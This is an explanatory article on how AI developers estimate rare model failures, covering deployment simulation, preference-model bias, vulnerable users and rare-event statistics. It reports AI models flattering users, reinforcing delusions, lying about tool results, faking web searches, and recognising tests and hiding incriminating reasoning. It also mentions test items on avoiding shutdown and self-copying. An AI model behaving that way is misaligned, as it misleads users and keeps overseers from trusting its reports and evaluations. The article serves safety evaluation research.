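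The preference model did not strongly favour disempowering answers, which is a better result than one might have expected from the thumbs-up ratings. It suggests that a developer can reduce the bias in raw ratings by training on more carefully chosen comparisons. But the preference model did not reliably protect against disempowering answers either, even though its training was supposed to reward honesty and harmlessness. A model trained on its scores could keep giving such answers about as often as before.

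People can disagree about what counts as a disempowering answer. In one published example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. asks the assistant to decide what they should do first. One answer tells the user to stop and eat, take a short break, and then work for 45 minutes. The other also advises eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first answer at 0.84 and the second at −0.14, and the researchers present the first as the disempowering one. Many people would call it sensible advice, since the user had asked the assistant to decide.

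Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was noisy. It sometimes gave different grades to answers with no apparent difference, or to answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The prompts were also artificial and chosen for their difficulty. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a preference for firm instructions than about a preference for confirming delusions.

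### Why more votes cannot correct the wrong sign

By the earlier formula, a failure with rate p lowers the win rate by p(W0 − W1), where W1 is the win rate when the model fails and W0 is the win rate otherwise. If judges like the bad behaviour, W1 is greater than W0, so the expression is negative and the failure raises the win rate.

Suppose a new version of an assistant is identical to the old one except that it flatters the user in 20% of conversations. Judges prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, although it serves them worse, and are evenly divided otherwise. The new version's true win rate is

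0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, or 52%.

With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so there is roughly a 10% chance that the new version will score below 50% and the developer will keep the older, better one by luck. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.5 points and that chance falls to about 3 in 100,000. The developer is then almost certain to choose the worse version, because the larger test measures the judges' preferences more precisely.

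Reweighting the prompts doesn't help either. A developer might reasonably count conversations with distressed people ten times as much as requests for recipes. If distressed people also prefer agreement, the extra weight increases the reward for agreeing with them.

The developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a reader's judgment of whether the answer could harm the user, or information about what happened afterwards. After the April incident, OpenAI said it would start giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. The ratings of Claude suggest that this would help with messages that people regret sending, but less with false beliefs, because the people who had adopted them were still pleased.

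Ratings are still useful. Users give a thumbs-down to wrong answers, broken code and misunderstood requests, and in most conversations they probably like what is good for them. Ratings are most likely to favor the worse answer in personal conversations, where an agreeable answer can feel like help.

### How many users may be vulnerable

The danger of an agreeable assistant depends partly on how many of its users are in a fragile state. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three groups.

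| Possible signs | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The numbers of people come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which multiplied the shares by ChatGPT's audience at the time. The three groups overlap, so their sizes can't be added together. In February 2026 OpenAI put the audience at more than 900 million a week but gave no new shares. If the October shares still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show possible signs of suicidal planning. In April, Information for Practice's *Voice-first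 chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026) excerpted a STAT article that still relied on the October shares.

These figures describe the users' mental state, not how often ChatGPT answered badly. Many people have psychosis or think about suicide without using a chatbot, so the figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. A person in crisis may have received a kind, careful reply with a helpline number.

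The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change them considerably, and that it has to accept some false alarms from its classifier to catch enough real cases. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 ordinary message in 10,000, the estimate for psychosis or mania would be 0.01% of messages even if no user had either.

Testers also need the shares of messages as weights for stratified sampling. In a random sample of 10,000 messages, they could expect only about one with signs of psychosis or mania and five with signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and the same 0.05% of those would be 1.3 million messages a day with signs of suicidal thoughts.

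Estimating the number of failures from these figures requires knowing how often ChatGPT answers such messages badly, but OpenAI published relative improvements instead. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, by a similar amount for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, which is a large difference across a million messages a day.

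OpenAI did publish absolute scores for its offline tests. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model's answers met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. The remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.3 million daily messages get poor answers, because OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to produce them. An answer can also fall short of the standards without doing serious harm.

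Later models seem to do better. OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, but outside researchers also found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The research group Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

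Experts don't always agree on what counts as a bad answer. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, but two reviewers rating the same answer agreed on whether it was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

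## Replaying real conversations with a model before release

The surest way to learn how often a new model fails with real users is to release it and count the failures, but by then they may already have harmed people. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation for estimating the count before release. The company takes conversations that people had with an older model and has the new model answer them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method and test it on OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Two of them, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, also led the experiments with simulated users' ratings described earlier.

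### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers draw users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, after software has removed identifying details. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that point and delete the old model's reply and everything after it. The new model, called the candidate, then writes its own reply.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. For each kind, old or new, a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) flags the replies that show it. The share flagged is the forecast rate for that behaviour. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real traffic and compare the two rates.

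This forecast weights each kind of prompt by how often people use it, as does a win rate measured on ordinary traffic, but it counts named failures instead of preferences. It therefore counts in full the faults that both models share, which cancel out in a win rate, as well as bad answers that users like. With a grader for flattery, OpenAI could have measured how often the April 2025 update flattered people, regardless of how many of them gave those answers a thumbs-up.

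The method counts a mild case and a lethal one the same within a category, so it doesn't measure severity. It does keep the categories separate, which makes changes in rare failures easier to see. In real traffic, graders flagged GPT-5.4 for fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and for unsafe answers about self-harm in about 4. A single overall failure rate would barely change if the self-harm figure doubled.

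Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate, help with violence, and replies that reinforce delusions. The other nine include lying about the results of a tool and claiming to have finished a task when the model has not. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer.

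The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and the coding agent Codex. Someone with an embarrassing or dangerous question may well choose a temporary chat, so the rates could be too low for the most sensitive subjects.

### How accurate the forecasts were

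Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main findings use the second set. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

The researchers tested whether the replay could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). These cases come from all three releases and cover only forbidden content, because Challenging Prompts has no scores for the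 other categories.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the baseline, Challenging Prompts, concerned extremism. None of the models had failed an extremism prompt in that set, so the baseline predicted no change, which the researchers scored as wrong. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the baseline in 7. It seems fair to count the extremism misses, since a test that every model passes can't predict an increase in failures, but the replay's correct predictions on extremism were also based on only a few flagged replies. When small changes are included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

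Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. Some forecasts, including some for GPT-5.4, were much further off.

| Behaviour (flagged replies per 100,000) | GPT-5.2, real traffic | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
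| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and would have warned OpenAI that the behaviour was about to triple. But encouragement of emotional reliance was forecast to fall slightly, and it rose to about two and a half times its old rate. The forecast was also wrong for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate was about a sixth of GPT-5.2's, and the real rate was three times GPT-5.2's.

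Overall, the replay was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Developers are most interested in large changes, but they don't know in advance which changes will be large.

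The replay's rates also beat estimates based on Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected errors in the baselines after seeing the outcomes. The original March forecasts, the only ones they made before the release, did not significantly beat either baseline.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the prompts were the same, so any difference between these replies and the real ones had to come from the simulation. Most of the large errors came from the simulation, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT's users get, and says it has since fixed this.

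There is some evidence of improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives a median error of a factor of 1.2 for a replay of GPT-5.5's own traffic. The card also forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce forbidden sexual content 40% more often than GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

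The same grader produces both the rate forecast before release and the rate measured afterwards, so the two can match even if both are wrong. For example, a grader that misses half of the dangerous answers about medicines before release will probably miss half of them afterwards.

### What 1 in 200,000 means

OpenAI says that, in its experiments, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It doesn't explain how it got this figure, but three of the four samples contained about 200,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of that size, and would be absent 37% of the time.

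At a billion messages a day, a failure with a rate just below this floor could happen nearly 5,000 times a day. That rate may be tolerable for calculator hacking, but not for instructions that could kill someone.

If a failure would appear only once on average in a sample, its absence doesn't rule it out. By the rule of three, finding no failures in a sample of 200,000 excludes only rates above about 1 in 67,000, or 15,000 failures in a billion messages.

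Misbehaviour that nobody has thought of must be more common still for an audit to find it reliably. Before examining GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues calculated how common, assuming that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. Even with ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any would be at most 5%. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4, but a behaviour slightly rarer than 1 in 35,000 could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion messages.

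Only one success supports the assumption about what the audit can detect. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their audit found it, so OpenAI would have caught the behaviour before release if it had been using the method. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment the team knew of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, and it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would detect rarer behaviour.

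The researchers don't claim to measure the most extreme risks. They suggest later versions could use stratified sampling, but this would not help if a new model had an ability that no old conversation would bring out.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. In its work on how models reason about oversight, OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

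Replayed conversations began with real users, so they should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. The researchers measured this with GPT-5.2, using both its written reasoning and its answers.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
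| The model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests included mathematics competitions and coding exercises, which are easy to recognise as tests from their format. The second row matters more for safety. In 44% of runs of an alignment test that gave the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested.

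Real and replayed traffic match closely partly because the transcripts come from the same source and differ only in the last answer. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations it had taken part in. In a real forecast, the candidate continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier answers, and it might notice the change of style and suspect a test. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* thought that unexpected tool results also often make models think they are being tested, and that this explains why the rate was higher in real traffic.

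A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Transformer quotes the testing organisation Apollo Research as saying that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, because Astra showed more evaluation awareness. Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that reveal a test, but several of OpenAI's graders depend on readable reasoning and would become less reliable if models hid more of it.

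### Long conversations and tools

A replay ends after one answer, because the user's next message was a response to the old model. Suppose the old model told someone that their neighbours were probably spying on them, and the user replied with more evidence. If the new model suggests talking to a doctor instead, that reply no longer makes sense, and nobody knows how the user would have responded to the suggestion.

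The researchers could have had another model play the user, but in early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. That may be true of most of the 20 categories, but the conversations about persecution that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's traffic typically lasted at least 30 exchanges. A replay that starts at the thirtieth exchange can test whether the new model goes along with the delusion, but not whether it would have let the conversation get that far.

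Agents pose a similar problem at every step, because each action depends on the result of the one before. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. To make the responses more realistic, they gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

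The researchers then gave a GPT-5.4 judge a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated run about half the time. The researchers had refined the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so another judge might tell the runs apart more often. A convincing response may also be wrong about something important. For example, if a new agent deletes a file that the old one left alone, the simulator has to guess what would have broken.

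OpenAI used this approach for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more severe misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks. OpenAI later added a warning to the model's system card that finding no failures in alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable.

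After incidents with a model built for long agent tasks, OpenAI concluded that useful tests should match real runs in their mix and length.

### What outsiders can check

All of this requires recent private conversations, which only the developer has. As one solution, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep, secure access to verify developers' safety claims, since much of the relevant information is legitimately confidential.

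OpenAI's researchers also tested whether public conversations could substitute for private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They then compared the rates of 19 behaviours in those answers with estimates from private traffic.

Replaying WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect, given that they were two or three years old. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Replaying them also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, their predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

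Individual forecasts could still be far off. Across the five models, 95% fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 in 100,000. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks than for the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

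Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to judge without knowing how sure the model was.

Finally, they had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts each, and used GPT-5.4 to flag anything it judged misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which ordered 53 of the 55 possible pairs the same way.

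Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. A model's everyday faults may reflect a general tendency that also governs how it behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, and so hide rare, severe failures much as a win rate does. They don't know which is right. But the WildChat ranking must depend almost entirely on common faults, because 10,000 answers per model are too few to show the rare ones.

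## Estimating failures too rare to sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its replay to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure a thousand times rarer would still happen five times in a billion messages, and a tester would need about 600 million answers for a good chance of seeing it once. Statisticians have two other ways to estimate the probability of an event they have rarely or never seen. They can measure how close ordinary cases come to the event and extrapolate, as engineers do with river levels before building a flood wall, or they can sample from a source where the event is common and then correct for the change of source.

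Researchers have tried both on language models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the subject as "still in its infancy", and most experiments so far involve small models, single answers or single words.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

If a model fails once in 1,000 answers to one prompt and once in a million answers to another, a test that samples one answer to each will almost certainly rate both as safe. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p and forecast how high it will reach among the many more prompts of a deployment. They convert each p to a score, using natural logarithms:

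ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. A probability of 1 in a billion scores −3.03, 1 in a million scores −2.63, 1 in 100 scores −1.53, and 1 in 2 scores 0.37.

The tester takes the ten highest scores and notes what share of the test prompts scored at least that high. With 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 reach the tenth-highest score and 1 in 1,000 reach the highest. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and record losses, the maximum of many random draws tends towards one of three families of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, its logarithm then falls in a straight line at high scores:

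log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The tester fits a and b to the ten points by least squares, and a comes out negative. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, the tester looks for the score Q that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. There S(Q) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

and, because log(1/n) is −log n,

Q = −(log n + b) / a.

The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−Q)). The paper prints the formula for Q with −b in place of +b, apparently by a slip.

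Suppose that, among 1,000 test prompts, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the tenth-riskiest has 1 in a million, and the eight between them fall on a straight line joining the two. The scores of those two prompts are −2.220 and −2.626, and the logarithms of their shares (1/1,000 and 10/1,000) are −6.908 and −4.605. The line has slope a = −5.68 and intercept b = −19.52. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so Q is −1.41, and the forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt is 0.017, or about 1 in 60.

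The probability was 1 in 10^6 at the 1-in-100 prompt and 1 in 10^4 at the 1-in-1,000 prompt, so the exponent shrank by a third. It shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000, which is a probability of about 1 in 60. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99.6% for 100,000 prompts. It would also give 99% for 1,000 prompts, where the highest probability is already known to be 1 in 10,000. Forecasts made with that formula could not have been as accurate as the researchers report, so the sign error is probably only in the text.

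The same line also gives the chance of at least one failure when each of the 100,000 prompts gets a single answer. In this example the chance is about 10%, although even the riskiest prompt is expected to fail only about once in 60 tries. That prompt contributes about a sixth of the total, and the rest comes from many smaller risks.

Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with training, during which the logarithm of a language model's average prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. They suggest that picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation and might follow a similar law. They offer this as an intuition, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts were.

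### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test measured whether Claude models would reveal how to make or handle 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. For every prompt, the researchers calculated the probability that the tested model would produce a specific sentence containing the information, which takes one pass through the model and no sampling. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

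The straight-line method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The researchers also fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses all the scores instead of just the top ten. The straight-line method underestimated the true value in 34% of forecasts, while the log-normal fit underestimated it in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer to its developer than it is.

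The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. With larger test sets of 1,000 prompts, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

The choice of method mattered more when the researchers forecast how many prompts would be dangerous. They estimated the share of prompts on which the model would have more than a given probability, such as 50%, of producing a revealing keyword, using test sets in which that share was too small to measure. The straight line's estimates were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, and the log-normal fit's by 3.3 to 4.0. A slightly wrong curve can give a tolerable estimate of the worst prompt but an estimate of how often such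 prompts occur that is off by a factor of thousands.

One fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained the keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce the keyword in more than half its answers. This is better evidence about real answers, but it covers only much more common failures, since the lowest nonzero rate a tester can measure with 500 answers is 1 in 500.

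Jones and colleagues also tried the method on ordinary uses. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. When no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice the more likely one, forecasts of the bad choice's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal fit. A model's answers to written questions may be weak evidence of what it does when it can act.

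The largest deployments in these tests had about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion messages means extrapolating a millionfold. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far, but nobody can check this before release, and small errors in the ten points grow as the forecast extends further. In the worked example, if the riskiest prompt had a probability of 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 and the points still fell on a line, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 310.

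### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling does not extrapolate. The tester draws answers from a substitute model that fails often, then gives each answer a weight to correct for the substitution. For a fixed prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the substitute gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it is not. With k answers drawn from the substitute, the estimated failure probability is

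(1/k) × [ h(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ)p(xₖ)/q(xₖ) ].

The weight p(x)/q(x) works like the ratio of prompt frequencies described earlier for reweighting a test sample, but it applies to answers instead of prompts. A tester with access to both models can calculate the weight exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. On average, the estimate equals the true probability, as long as the substitute can produce every failure that the tested model can.

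Suppose a model has only one dangerous answer to a prompt and gives it once in 10,000 times, while a substitute gives the same answer half the time. Among 100 answers from the substitute, about 50 will be dangerous, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Their weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives about 0.0001, the correct probability. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about a million answers to be as precise.

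The method works badly when the substitute rarely produces the model's most likely failures. Suppose the model has two dangerous answers, A with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and B with 9 in 100,000. The substitute gives A half the time but B only once in 10,000. In 99 runs out of 100, a sample of 100 answers contains A many times and B not at all, and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining run, B appears with a weight of 0.9 and the estimate jumps to about 90 times the true rate. The average over all runs is correct, but a tester has only one run, and its estimate will probably look stable and be ten times too low.

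### Harmful answers to plain requests

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests described earlier, using a deliberately less safe version of each tested model as the substitute. They checked the estimates against the 10,000 answers to each request that they had sampled directly.

Those direct samples also showed that repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. At first, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to more of the requests than Llama-3.1-8B, but by 1,000 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B had given harmful answers to more of them.

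Importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested with 20 leading questions. The reduction in answers needed was largest where bad answers were rarest.

The direct samples were too small to check the lowest estimates. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The researchers also left out requests with no harmful answers. Some of their estimates were far lower than these rates, including 5 in a trillion for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the same request but 14% for one rewording of the request.

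That rewording came from another experiment, in which xAI's Grok-3 rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4 had about a 1-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and a 19% chance with the riskiest rewording. Because the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, the researchers checked by direct sampling on 100 requests. When they sampled 100 answers to each wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their riskiest rewordings. A tester who tries only one wording per dangerous topic may therefore get a precise estimate for that wording but learn little about the topic.

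With estimates for many prompts, a tester can predict the worst case among new ones. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 99.9% of prompts are at or below τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds it is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the worst case among the rest quite accurately. Because they split the rewordings at random, versions of the same request would have been in both parts, which makes the test easier than predicting the worst case among entirely new requests. The formula also needs F from the test set, so it can't estimate how many prompts exceed the highest value observed there. Jones and colleagues' line is meant to estimate that, and Angell and colleagues suggest fitting it to their own estimates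 instead of to the probability of one fixed sentence.

Their method needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models. Outsiders can still sample answers repeatedly and extrapolate from the results, but this costs much more.

### Learning where the failures are

A tester can also hold the model fixed and look for situations in which it fails. This approach goes back at least to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind study of agents controlling a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the humanoid failed if it fell over. Each run began from a random track or posture, and the median humanoid agent fell only once in about 110,000 runs.

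The researchers wanted to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation, but a well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide examples. They trained a predictor on data from earlier in the agent's training, when it still failed often. Then they tested the finished agent mainly in situations the predictor rated as dangerous. This took a median of 33 runs to find a fall and 5 to find a crash. Random testing took 3,100 times as many runs to find a fall and 198 times as many to find a crash.

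They also estimated the failure rate by reweighting the results with importance sampling. If f(x) is the true chance of failure in situation x, they proved that the most precise estimate comes from testing x in proportion to its normal frequency times the square root of f(x). A situation that is 100 times as likely to cause failure as another should therefore be tested 10 times as often, relative to how often each normally occurs. The predictor only has to get the relative danger of situations right, so overestimating every risk tenfold doesn't change the choice of tests. Even a poor predictor gives the right answer on average if it never assigns zero risk to a situation that can cause failure, though it may need far more runs.

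The saving depends on the finished agent failing in much the same situations as its weaker predecessors. This is plausible for a body learning to balance, but less certain for a language model that has gained a new tool or learned to recognise a test, because earlier versions may never have failed in the same way.

### Single words with probabilities of one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define low-probability estimation as the problem of using a model and a precise description of its inputs to estimate the probability of an output too rare to sample. So that they could check their estimates, they used three models with one, two and four layers, far fewer than a commercial model has, and inputs made of random tokens (words or pieces of words) in eight styles, such as Spanish or Python code. Each model always output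 its highest-scoring token, and the rare event was that it output one particular token.

The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs in each style to get reference probabilities. They kept tokens whose probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Random sampling would usually miss such a token in so few runs.

Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the target token more likely. They also tried extrapolating from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. One such method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, treating the two parts as independent. With n inputs this produces n² artificial combinations, so 65,536 real runs yield about 4.3 billion. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation,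 and both beat random sampling.

Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop the activation methods, because importance sampling can't work unless the search finds a failure. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the chance that a random input produces it is easy to calculate. A severe failure might similarly depend on a trigger that testers have no realistic way to find.

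In 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* covered the same models and range of probabilities, but changed both the estimation method and how it was scored. The new method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 1 in a billion, for instance, is the product of nine steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10, which is easy to measure. The method starts with a set of activations and measures, for each one, how far the target token is from being the model's top choice. It discards the activations that are furthest away, copies and slightly alters the rest, and repeats this until some make the target token the top choice. The estimate is the product of the fractions of activations kept at each step.

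The scoring had a weakness too. Wu and Hilton's measure of error depends on R, the true probability divided by the estimate:

error = R − ln R − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets an error of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work, but an estimate of zero makes the error infinite, and the importance-sampling methods often return zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer with a real model wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu's measure stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

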